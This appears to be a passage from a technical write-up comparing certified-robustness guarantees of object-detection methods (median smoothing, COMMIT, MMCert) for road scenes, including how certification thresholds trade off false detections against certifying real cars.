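| Median smoothing, Chiang and colleagues | Covered by certified recall, the share of real objects that keep an accurate box | Covered by certified precision, which limits the number of boxes after an attack |
| COMMIT | Covered for one car ahead | Not covered |
| MMCert on road images | Covered where "not free" is certified | Covered where "free road" is certified |

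Each entry holds only within the method's threat model. Chiang and colleagues' certificate covers small changes to an image, so it gives no guarantee against a laser attack that adds 60 points to the point cloud of an empty road.

COMMIT's method could also certify that a detector reports no cars on an empty road. The certifier would take the highest confidence of any box in an empty scene and compute a high percentile of it instead of a low one. If this stayed below 0.8 for every allowed change, no false car could be reported. Huang and colleagues test only scenes with a car. Lowering the threshold would make real cars easier to certify but empty roads harder. SECOND's confidence never stayed above 0.8, so it would need a lower threshold to certify any car, and only a test on empty roads could show how many false cars that would produce.
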